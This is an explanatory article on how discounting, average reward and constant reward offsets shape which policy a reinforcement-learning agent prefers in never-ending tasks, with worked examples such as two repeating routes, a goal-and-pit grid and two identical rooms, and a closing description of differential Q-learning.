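# Discounting, average reward and reward offsets: how the objective for a never-ending task shapes what a learning agent does

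## Tasks that never end and the ways to score them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes a state (the situation it is in), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that determines which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to earn more reward. An agent that runs for a long time collects a long list of rewards, so its designer has to define "more" by choosing how to turn that list into a single score.

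*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a test problem in which a program manages a queue for ten servers. The queue never empties, so the task has no last step. Customers come in four grades, paying 1, 2, 4 or 8. At each step the program either accepts the customer at the head of the queue, who then occupies a server, or turns that customer away for a reward of 0. Each busy server has a 6% chance of becoming free at each step. The state is the number of free servers and the grade of the next customer. A sensible policy turns away low-paying customers when few servers are free.

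The queue is a continuing task, which means that it has no final step and every later reward counts towards the agent's score. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as other examples. An episodic task comes in separate runs, and nothing after the end of a run counts towards that run's score. Games and mazes are episodic. So is a conversation with a chatbot, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses as an example of a run whose length depends on what both sides do. *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) points out that credit does not carry over between runs, so a move late in one game earns nothing from the next game, even if it made that game easier.

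An ending is a final step after which nothing more is added to the agent's score, as if every later reward were 0. A reset returns the agent to a starting state. Wan and colleagues describe a house-cleaning robot that gets caught in cables and asks someone to put it back on its dock. In a continuing task, this reset is an ordinary step, perhaps with a penalty, and the rewards afterwards still count. Whether a fall, crash or rescue is an ending or a reset depends on how the designer defines the task as much as on what physically happens.

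### Three scores

The rewards, in order, are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. If they depend on chance, each score below is an expected value.

- The undiscounted total is r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …
- The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. For a task that never ends, γ has to be below 1.
- The average reward, or reward rate, is (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows without limit.

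The total reward is the natural score for a short game, but it doesn't work well when rewards never end. A policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total, so the total can't be used to rank them. If rewards have mixed signs, the total may not even exist. For example, the running total of +1, −1, +1, −1, … alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) therefore defines the total only for non-negative rewards, where it always has a value (possibly infinite), and defines the other two scores for any bounded rewards.

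The average reward distinguishes the two policies, scoring them 1 and 2. But it ignores anything that happens for only a limited time, so a policy that wastes its first thousand steps and then does well has the same average as one that does well throughout. In the extreme case, a task ends and its total reward is finite, which makes the average zero, as Gao (2021) notes in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the average therefore can't rank policies in episodic tasks modelled with a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever, because every policy scores 0.

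Discounting works in both settings. If no reward exceeds R, the return cannot exceed R/(1−γ). The return from one step equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step, and an algorithm can improve its estimates by applying that relation repeatedly. When γ is below 1, each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This produces the convergence guarantees that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the advantages of discounting.

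The drawback of discounting is that it builds in a preference for early reward. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a delay of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. Sometimes the preference is part of the task, for instance when money now is worth more than money later. Discounting can also represent the risk that the run ends early. If the run stops with probability 1−γ at every step, the agent survives to collect the reward at delay t with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher add a caveat that is important for questions about shutdown: a fixed γ describes a risk that is the same whatever the agent does, and it may misdescribe a risk that depends on the agent's state or actions.

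### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). The effective horizon is this sum, which is roughly how many steps ahead a discounting agent still gives rewards much weight.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight at 10 steps' delay | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
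| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A reward's weight shrinks gradually with distance, with no sudden drop at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still carry 37% of the total weight. Dewanto and Gallagher show that ignoring all rewards from step τ onwards changes the return by at most γ^τ·R/(1−γ), where R is the largest possible reward magnitude. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, returns can reach 100, and the bound first falls below 1 at τ = 459.

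Small changes in γ can change the horizon a lot. The horizons for 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 are about 33, 50 and 100 steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) used the horizon rather than γ itself to predict how many training updates an agent needed to move from one kind of policy to another. A linear formula in the horizon and one other setting predicted this number to within about 9% in every case. The formula adds about 15 updates for each extra step of horizon.

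The discount factor γ sets a lifetime in steps, so the lifetime in seconds depends on how long each step lasts. Murphy observes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of two seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), which concerns controllers for an experimental type of engine, therefore fixes a window of physical time first and derives γ from it. A window of 100 time units with one action every 10 units contains 10 steps, which gives γ = 0.9. Acting twice as often over the same window would require γ = 0.95.

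### When the starting state drops out

Average reward is a convenient score only if a policy has the same average from every starting state. It does if the policy always leads the agent eventually into the same set of states, and the agent then keeps moving among them forever. Dewanto and Gallagher call a task unichain when this holds for every policy. The queue is unichain because servers become free whatever the program does, and the effect of an early mistake fades. A building with two locked rooms, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2, is not unichain, because the average depends on which room the agent starts in.

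Wan and colleagues designed their tasks without resets to meet a weaker condition, that the agent can get from any state to any other, ignoring states it passes through only temporarily. The best achievable average reward is then the same from every state, although a bad policy may still get stuck in different places. They give Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up once it has fallen, as an example of a task that fails the condition. Without resets, no algorithm is guaranteed to find a good policy for Hopper, because a learner has to try actions and one of them may be irreversible.

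When the average reward is a single number, the discounted return multiplied by 1−γ approaches it as γ approaches 1. In a finite task, at least one policy, called Blackwell-optimal, has the highest discounted return for every γ close enough to 1. At smaller γ, the policy with the highest discounted return may not have the highest average reward.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designer adds a reward offset, a constant c, to the reward of every step. In a continuing task the discounted return becomes

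(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = (old return) + c/(1−γ).

Adding a constant c to every reward raises every discounted value by c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1. It also raises every policy's average reward by c. Neither increase depends on the state, action or policy, so the ranking of policies and the margins between them stay the same. However, Naik and colleagues found that standard learning methods perform much worse under such a shift.

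With an ending after T steps, the sum stops early and the offset contributes

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), or cT when γ = 1.

The extra term now depends on T, which the policy can usually influence, so a positive offset favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1 again, a run of 10 steps gains 0.96, a run of 100 steps gains 6.3, and a run that never ends gains the full 10. These gains differ because the offset adds c to the reward at every step of the run but leaves the reward at 0 after the run ends. If the designer also added c at every step after the end, forever, the offset would not change the ranking of policies.

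The constant does no harm in an episodic task if every run lasts equally long. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), for example, used positive rewards by default in two tasks of fixed length. In the one task where the agent could end the run, it allowed only negative rewards, because ending the run generally meant success and positive rewards would have given the agent a reason to delay.

Sometimes nobody chooses the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines functions learned from people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. Adding any constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preferences, but if someone then uses the function as a reward in runs of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the run is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to train with explicit steps after the ending,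 each with reward 0, which provides a reference point for the constant.

### A goal and a pit

A small penalty per step can make failing early score better than reaching the goal. Suppose γ = 1 and each step gives a reward of −0.1. A goal 15 steps away gives a reward of 1, a pit 2 steps away gives 0, and reaching either one ends the run. Walking to the goal totals 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and walking into the pit totals −0.2, so an agent that heads straight for the pit is maximising its score correctly.

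| Added to each step | Reward per step | Goal | Pit | Never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | falls without limit | pit |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | goal |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | grows without limit | never finishing |

For a step reward of s, the goal yields 1 + 15s and the pit yields 2s, so the goal beats the pit when s is above −1/13. When s is above 0, wandering beats both. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal therefore has to choose s from a narrow range, between about −0.077 and 0, and can't work out that range from the task objective, "reach the goal", alone.

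Discounting moves the upper edge of the band. If the step reward is still +0.1 and the first step counts at full weight, then at γ = 0.99 wandering forever is worth 10 and reaching the goal is worth about 2.3. At γ = 0.9, wandering is worth 1 and reaching the goal is worth 1.02, so finishing is slightly better.

Gao works through a richer version, a grid of three rows and four columns with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. A fifth of the robot's moves go in the wrong direction. Only the reward for each step changes between cases. When the penalty per step is above 1.6284, the best policy generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1. With a penalty between 0.085 and 0.4278, the robot takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts some risk of slipping into the bad one. At 0.04 it takes detours for safety, and below 0.0221 it repeatedly bumps into walls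 to avoid any risk. If the step reward is positive, it never leaves.

### Best policy, learned policy, trained system

This arithmetic shows which policy is best under the learning objective, which combines the reward, the discounting and the treatment of endings. Experiments are needed to show which policy an algorithm actually finds. Wan and colleagues ran four standard algorithms on five simulated-robot tasks without resets. In three of the tasks, none of the four learned a reasonable policy in most runs. One of these tasks was Swimmer, in which a snake-like robot's recorded angles could grow without limit as it turned. Rewriting the angles to stay within a single full turn left the task mathematically the same, with the same best policy, but it raised the performance of three of the algorithms by between 347% and 1,608%.

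The discount factor γ can be part of the task or part of the solution method. Dewanto and Gallagher count it as part of the task when discounting is inherent, as with interest on money or an ongoing chance that someone switches a robot off, and as part of the solution method otherwise. For continuing tasks, Naik and colleagues likewise treat γ as a setting of the algorithm. They take average reward as the goal and judge γ by how much average reward the resulting policy earns.

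A system's training score does not determine what it pursues elsewhere. After training, the policy may run where nobody computes a reward and encounter states that were absent from training. An agent that learned to wander in Gao's grid may have learned to avoid exits, or merely to stay close to its starting square. Both habits can earn the same score in that grid, but they lead to different behaviour in a building where the agent starts beside a door.

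## Two repeating routes: how the discount factor decides which one an agent prefers

In a never-ending task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two routes that start and end at the same junction. Route A takes one step and gives a reward of 1. Route B takes 100 steps and gives a reward of 150, all of it on the last step. Route B therefore has the higher average reward, at 1.5 per step compared with 1 for Route A.

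The discounted value of always taking A is 1/(1−γ). The discounted value of always taking B is 150γ⁹⁹/(1−γ¹⁰⁰), because the first reward of 150 arrives after 99 steps and another follows every 100 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Always A | Always B | Better discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.004 | A |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 87 | A |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 200 | 232 | B |
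| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,427 | B |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that maximises its discounted return takes Route A forever and gives up a third of the reward it could have earned. In the time it takes to go round Route B once, Route A gives a reward of 1 a hundred times. Those rewards are worth 63.4 together, because the early ones are barely discounted. The 150 at the end of Route B is multiplied by only 0.37, which makes it worth 55.5. At γ = 0.995 the two values are 78.8 and 91.3, so the agent takes Route B instead. On either route the agent is back at the junction after 100 steps, so the same comparison applies in every round.

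Route A can be the right choice. If the agent really has a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, it can expect to collect 100 on Route A before that happens and only 87 on Route B. The choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted a high long-run average and set γ to 0.99 for computational convenience.

### Blackwell optimality and its threshold

The two routes are worth the same at γ ≈ 0.9923, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 130 steps. Route B is better at every discount factor between that value and 1, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy.

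David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the argument in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). A fixed policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the formula for Route B. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it either is zero everywhere or crosses zero a finite number of times. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so the total number of crossings is also finite. Beyond the last crossing below 1, the ranking of the policies stays the same.

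Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy with the best discounted value is also Blackwell-optimal. A designer who knew this threshold could set γ slightly above it, run an ordinary discounted algorithm and get a policy that also has the highest average reward.

Below the threshold, raising γ doesn't always help. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first is worth 1 at any γ. The second leads to a reward of 6 and then a loss of 8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². The first action is best below γ = 0.25, the second is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first is best again above 0.5. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the agent switch from the Blackwell-optimal action to the second one. The third action is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9, which equals 1 at γ = 0.75 and is lower everywhere else. This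 tie puts the threshold at 0.75, even though the first action is already optimal from 0.5 upwards. Grand-Clément and Petrik also construct tasks in which the better of two policies changes as many times as desired as γ rises.

The threshold can lie extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study tasks shaped like the junction, where the agent either stays put for a reward of 0 or goes round a loop. Subtracting 1 from every reward puts the two routes in this form without changing the threshold of 0.9923. A then gives 0 at every step, and B gives −1 for 99 steps and then 149. With some other rewards along the loop, the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the loop's length as the loop gets longer.

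Chance makes the problem worse. In another of their constructions, the agent can do nothing and get a reward of 0, or get a reward of −1 for attempting to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Suppose there are ten states, and an attempt succeeds only if nine steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/10. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so its average reward is 1. But it will need about a billion attempts, and a discounting agent finds them worthwhile only if its effective horizon is around a billion steps.

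A designer who knows the size of the task can calculate a γ that is guaranteed to be high enough, but the guarantee is usually too loose to use. For the two routes, with 100 states and whole-number rewards up to 150, the general bound of Allamigeon and colleagues guarantees the Blackwell-optimal policy at an effective horizon of about 10³² steps, although the horizon needed is only 130. If the designer cares only about the average reward and nothing in the task is random, an older bound that they cite lowers the guaranteed horizon to 1.2 billion steps. *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a tighter bound for the average, but Allamigeon and colleagues point out that evaluating it requires computing the policies with the highest average reward, which are what the designer was trying to find.

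In practice, designers find a good γ by trial. Dewanto and Gallagher estimated a threshold of about 0.83 for a small grid-navigation task. Their learner settled on worse policies when γ was below the threshold, and took longer to reach a good one when γ was further above it. The threshold also moved when they changed the number of states or a constant in the reward function, so a value that works for one task may fail on a slightly larger version of it. They also cite a finding that when rewards are rare, a γ below the threshold can work better, because the learner's estimates improve by more than the objective worsens.

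### What the average leaves out

A formula in Dewanto and Gallagher's paper shows where the switch between the routes comes from. When γ is close to 1,

discounted value ≈ average reward/(1−γ) + bias,

and the error shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1. The bias is the policy's differential value at the starting state, meaning the total amount by which its rewards run ahead of or behind its own average.

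On Route A every reward equals the average, so the bias is 0. On Route B the agent's total reward falls 1.5 further behind the average with each unpaid step. It is 148.5 behind after 99 steps, and the payment then makes up the difference. The total is 74.25 behind on average over the loop, so the bias is −74.25. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes the total reward as oscillating around a straight line whose slope is the average reward and whose intercept is the bias. For Route B, that line is 1.5T − 74.25, where T is the number of steps.

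The agent prefers route B once B's advantage in average reward, 0.5 per step, multiplied by the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), outweighs its bias of −74.25. This puts the threshold at an effective horizon of 148.5 steps, reasonably close to the exact figure of 130. A small advantage in average reward combined with a long wait for the reward moves the threshold discount factor closer to 1.

An agent that maximises average reward takes Route B with no γ to tune, but it ignores the bias. Suppose the agent can reach the junction by two roads of equal length, one with no penalty and the other with a penalty of 1,000. If it then follows Route B forever, its average reward is 1.5 whichever road it took. A discounting agent avoids the penalty at any γ above 0.

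Bias optimality breaks this kind of tie. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) defines a bias-optimal policy as one with the highest bias, from every starting state, among the policies with the highest average reward. The free road gives a bias 1,000 higher, so the agent takes it. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) presents a learning algorithm that maximises the average first and then the bias.

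Some policies tie on both average and bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a task with two policies that each collect a total reward of 2 before reaching a final state worth nothing. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 2, but they collect the reward at different times. Distinguishing them requires a further criterion from a series that Arthur Veinott introduced in 1969. The series starts with the average and the bias, and a Blackwell-optimal policy satisfies every criterion in it. By contrast, if every policy keeps returning the agent to every state, no part of the task happens only once, and the policy with the highest average is already Blackwell-optimal.

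### Total reward when states repeat

In a task that ends, the designer often cares about the undiscounted total reward and uses the discounted return as a stand-in. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ may not close the gap between the two if the agent can revisit states.

The example has two ordinary states and a terminal state. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second state, the agent can end the run for a reward of −1 or return to the first state for a reward of γ. Ending the run gives a total of −2 and a discounted return of −1 − γ. Going back and forth forever gives a discounted return of −1, which is higher for every γ between 0 and 1. But each round trip lowers the undiscounted total by 1 − γ, so that total falls without limit.

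The example depends on a reward that changes with the discount factor, so each γ defines a different task. It is therefore consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns one task with fixed rewards. If the reward for returning is fixed at 0.99, ending the run becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.9967.

Yin and colleagues also prove a general upper bound on how much total reward an agent loses by learning from discounted returns. Two of the bound's three terms shrink to zero as the agent's value estimates become more accurate. The third, which better estimates don't reduce, is proportional to L(1−γ)M, where L is the greatest possible length of a run and M is the largest value estimate that the agent can represent. If the agent can go in circles forever, L is infinite and so is the bound. The theorem then offers no guarantee, but the loss may still be small, and it may still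 shrink as γ rises.

The practical case against simply raising γ is stronger. In simulated walking tasks with runs of up to 8,000 steps, γ = 0.999 produced discounted returns above 1,000. Yin and colleagues say the neural networks had trouble fitting returns this large. They instead kept γ lower and added a constant to every recorded reward in a run, chosen so that runs with higher total rewards also had higher discounted returns. Because the constant differs between runs, it can change the ranking of equally long runs, which an ordinary reward offset cannot do. With γ = 0.97, the method improved performance in all four control tasks they tried.

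Yin and colleagues also varied the value assigned to the ending, which is normally 0. In CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, balancing forever is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. When the ending was worth 100.1, one standard algorithm learned to drop the pole within ten steps. With the usual value of 0, it kept the pole up for the full 500 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent receives −1 per step until it swings a jointed arm high enough, an ending worth −100.1 had the opposite effect, and the agents never finished.

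### Decisions that take different amounts of time

So far the agent has been scored step by step, but the designer could instead treat each trip as one decision. Choosing A then takes 1 step and earns 1, and choosing B takes 100 steps and earns 150. A problem in which decisions can differ in duration is called a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward rate in an SMDP as total reward divided by total time. By that measure, A still earns 1 per step and B earns 1.5.

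Now the designer adds 10 to the reward for every decision. Route A earns 11 in 1 step, a rate of 11 per step. Route B earns 160 in 100 steps, a rate of 1.6 per step. The agent switches to Route A, although the designer added the same constant to both routes.

| Change to the rewards | Rate on Route A | Rate on Route B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Add 10 per decision | 11 | 1.6 |
| Add 10 per step | 11 | 11.5 |

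Adding a constant c to the reward for each decision raises the reward rate by c divided by the decision's duration, so a positive c favours short decisions and a negative c favours long ones. Here any c above about 0.505 reverses the choice. An offset that is harmless when every step counts equally therefore stays harmless only if the designer makes it proportional to duration, adding 10 for choosing A and 1,000 for choosing B.

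Scoring routes by reward per decision would avoid the reversal, since 11 is still less than 160, but it doesn't account for how long a route takes. A third route that took 100 steps and gave a reward of 50 would score higher than Route A on that measure, even though it gave half as much reward per step.

A learning algorithm for these problems has to account for the time each decision takes. SMART, an older algorithm that Shtossel and colleagues describe, multiplies the current reward rate by the decision's duration and subtracts the result from the decision's reward. With the original rewards and a rate of 1.5, Route A scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and Route B scores 150 − 150 = 0, so B is better. With a bonus of 10 per decision and a rate of 11, A scores 11 − 11 = 0 and B scores 160 − 1,100 = −940, so A is better. The subtraction is correct in both cases, but it can't undo the bonus's effect because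 the bonus has changed which route has the higher rate.

The agent also has to estimate the rate from experience. SMART divides the total reward so far by the total time, so its estimate adapts slowly if conditions change. Shtossel and colleagues propose averaging the rates of individual decisions with a modified harmonic mean, and report better results in a two-state problem and in Bitcoin trading, both with shifting rewards. But the harmonic mean can differ from total reward divided by total time, even when conditions are stable. An agent that takes each route once earns 151 in 101 steps, a rate of about 1.495, but the harmonic mean of 1 and 1.5 is 1.2. The two measures agree when every decision earns the same reward, just as the harmonic mean of a car's speeds equals its average speed when it covers the same distance at each speed.

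Durations may be uncertain too. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, prove that a family of average-reward algorithms converges in semi-Markov problems even when the agent must estimate expected durations as it learns. The proof requires the errors in those estimates to go to zero. Until then, these errors can affect the agent's choice as much as errors in the rewards. For example, an agent that believed Route B took 160 steps would estimate that route's reward rate at 0.94 and choose Route A.

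## The argument that discounting gives no objective when policies are limited

With Routes A and B, almost every discount factor gave a best policy, though sometimes it was the one with the lower average reward. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that large learning systems may have no best policy at all, because discounting in a continuing task can fail to define one when the agent can't represent every policy.

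Under the usual definition for discounting, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A policy's value in a state is the discounted return the agent can expect from there onwards. The definition doesn't rank two policies when each is better in some states. But Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that one policy is best in every state at once, provided the agent can choose its action separately in each state. An agent can do this if it stores its policy as a table with a row for every state.

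A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states can't set its behavior in each state independently, because training that changes what it does in one state also changes what it does in similar states. It therefore usually can't represent the policy that is best in every state, and the policies it can represent may each be better in some states and worse in others.

### Two rooms that look the same

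Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, X and Y, whatever it does. In each room it presses a left or a right button. Left gives a reward of 10 in X and 0 in Y, and right gives 0 in X and 9.5 in Y. The rooms look identical and the agent has no memory, so it has to follow the same rule in both. The values below are for γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
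| Always left | 52.6 | 47.4 | 5 |
| Always right | 45 | 50 | 4.75 |
| Left in X, right in Y | 97.6 | 97.4 | 9.75 |

The last policy is best from both rooms, but this agent can't follow it. Of the other two, always pressing left is better from X and always pressing right is better from Y. Choosing at random doesn't help, because increasing the probability of pressing left always raises the value from X and lowers the value from Y. So no available policy is at least as good as all the others from both rooms.

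In this example the conflict disappears when γ is above 0.95, because always pressing left then has the higher value from both rooms. But the designer of a realistic task doesn't know where such a threshold lies, and Naik and colleagues add that most discounted algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. If both buttons paid 10, the conflict would remain at every γ below 1, but the two policies would have the same average reward, so the choice between them would matter little in the long run.

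Average reward gives each policy a single number, so always pressing left scores higher, 5 to 4.75. Naik and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that a best representable policy always exists under average reward. Their conclusion requires that a policy's average not depend on where the agent starts, a condition that fails in the building with two locked rooms. It also requires that some policy attain the highest score. A network that can push the probability of pressing left ever closer to 1 without reaching it has no best policy, although its average can get as close to 5 as the designer likes.

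### Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it

A designer could also get a single number by averaging a policy's discounted values over the states. The result depends on how much weight each state gets. One natural choice is to weight each state by the fraction of time the policy spends there in the long run. The discount factor then has no effect on how policies are ranked.

Write v(s) for the policy's discounted value in state s, r(s) for its expected reward on the next step and r(π) for its average reward. Then

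v(s) = r(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state).

Now average both sides over the states, using the fractions of time as weights, and call the average on the left V. The rewards r(s) average to r(π). The last term averages to γV, because if the weights give the chances of the agent's being in each state now, they also give the chances for the next step. So

V = r(π) + γV, which means V = r(π)/(1−γ).

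In the example, the agent spends half its time in each room. Always pressing left has a weighted value of (52.6 + 47.4)/2 = 50, which is 5/0.1, and always pressing right has 47.5, which is 4.75/0.1. A different γ would multiply both values by the same factor. Dewanto and Gallagher set out this derivation and credit the result to Singh and colleagues in 1994. Naik and colleagues note that it holds whenever the weights on delayed rewards are fixed and have a finite sum.

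The routes already show that not every discounted algorithm maximises average reward regardless of γ. Naik and colleagues point out that common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the agent's current state, and don't average over the states it will visit later.

Dewanto and Gallagher's paper gives a formula for the change to a network that would raise the average reward fastest. The change has two parts. One makes actions with high discounted values more likely, and the other accounts for the new policy spending its time in different states. Algorithms that adjust a network step by step usually leave out the second part because it is hard to estimate. The omission matters less when γ is close to 1.

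In the two rooms the second part is zero, since the agent spends half its time in each room whatever it presses. An algorithm that uses only the first part therefore moves towards always pressing left at any γ, including 0.9, where the state-by-state definition can't rank the policies. So a learner can settle on a good policy even when that definition gives it no objective, although this isn't guaranteed in a task where actions affect which states the agent visits.

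### Fixing where the agent starts

Discounting does define an objective for a limited network if the designer scores each policy by its discounted return from the agent's starting state, or by the average over several possible starting states, because each policy then has a single score. If the agent starts in Y, always pressing right scores higher, by 50 to 47.4. If the starting room is random, always pressing left scores higher as long as the chance of starting in X is above about 26%.

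Naik and colleagues consider this option and object that it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. A long-lived agent may never return to the states where it started. In the example, always pressing right does better from Y only because its first reward comes one step sooner. Without discounting, the running total from pressing left is always higher from step 38 onward. At γ = 0.9, the rewards after that step carry less than 2% of the total weight.

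Whether this is a fault depends on the task. As with Route A, the discounted score is correct if the agent really has a 10% chance of being switched off at each step. It is also correct if the agent instead has a 10% chance of being reset to room Y at each step. The task then continues forever, and the long-run average is 5 for pressing right and 4.74 for pressing left. These are the discounted values from Y multiplied by 1−γ, so discounting from the starting state gives exactly the same ranking as average reward. This requires the resets to be equally likely whatever the agent does.

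The title of the 2019 paper therefore claims more than the argument supports. Discounting defines an objective once the designer chooses how much weight each starting state gets. The argument does show that this choice affects which policy is best when the agent's policies are limited, whereas an agent with a full table could ignore it.

### Deriving the discount factor from preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when a reward and a discount factor can express what a designer wants. They represent a goal as preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories.

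Four of their five axioms are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Given any two options, the designer either prefers one or finds them equally good. If the designer prefers A to B and B to C, the designer also prefers A to C. Mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the designer prefers. And if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by the expected value of a numerical utility. But these four axioms still allow the reward for a step to depend on everything that happened before it.

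The fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, removes that dependence. Take two histories and put the same observation and action, t, in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a history can be written as

utility of t followed by h = r(t) + γ(t) × (utility of h).

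The designer's preferences therefore determine the discount factor. If γ(t) is always the same number below 1, the objective is discounted. If it is always 1, the objective is total or average reward. The factor can also vary between steps, and a γ(t) that keeps returning to 0 can represent separate episodes. A designer who prefers to be paid sooner has a reason to discount, but one who would be just as happy with a payment in a year as with one today has preferences with γ = 1, and these axioms give that designer no reason to train with 0.9, even if doing so is convenient.

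Bowling and colleagues compare policies by the histories that each one produces from the first step. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected score is at least as high at every length beyond some point. With γ = 1 and a start in room Y, that point is step 38, and always pressing left is the better policy. This rule can also leave policies unranked. For example, if one policy's running total alternates between 1 and 0 and another's stays at 0.5, neither stays ahead. Bowling and colleagues describe the rule as only one simple way of handling endless sequences.

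The theorem also fixes the reward function except for its scale, so adding a reward offset changes the preferences that the rewards represent. For example, an offset can make a long history better than a short one. With a constant γ, however, an offset does not change the ranking of policies in a never-ending task, because the rule compares histories of equal length.

### Learning without a discount factor

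Q-learning, a standard discounted algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (Schwartz, 1993) introduced R-learning, a version that aims to maximize average reward. R-learning drops γ and keeps a running estimate of the average reward, which it subtracts from each reward before updating the table. It updates this estimate only when the agent takes the action ranked highest in its table.

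A companion paper, Schwartz's *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), explains that the subtraction accounts for time, because an agent that achieves nothing in a step forgoes the average reward it could otherwise have earned. In a small task with two loops, where the longer loop gave more reward per step, R-learning learned about seven times as fast as Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and more than forty times as fast with γ = 0.999. Schwartz had no proof that R-learning converges. The paper also shows that if every step carries a probability 1−γ of death, after which there is no more reward, the R-learning update becomes the Q-learning update.

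Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, developed a successor called differential Q-learning and proved that it converges. Suppose the agent takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. Let R̄ be its current estimate of the best achievable average reward, α a step size and η a positive constant. The algorithm then makes three calculations:

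1. δ = R − R̄ + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)
2. Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + αδ
3. R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The first line adds the reward to the value of the best action in the new state, subtracts the estimated average, and then subtracts the old estimate from this total. The difference measures how much better the step turned out than expected. The second line moves the table entry part of the way towards the total. The third line raises the estimated average if the difference is positive and lowers it if the difference is negative.

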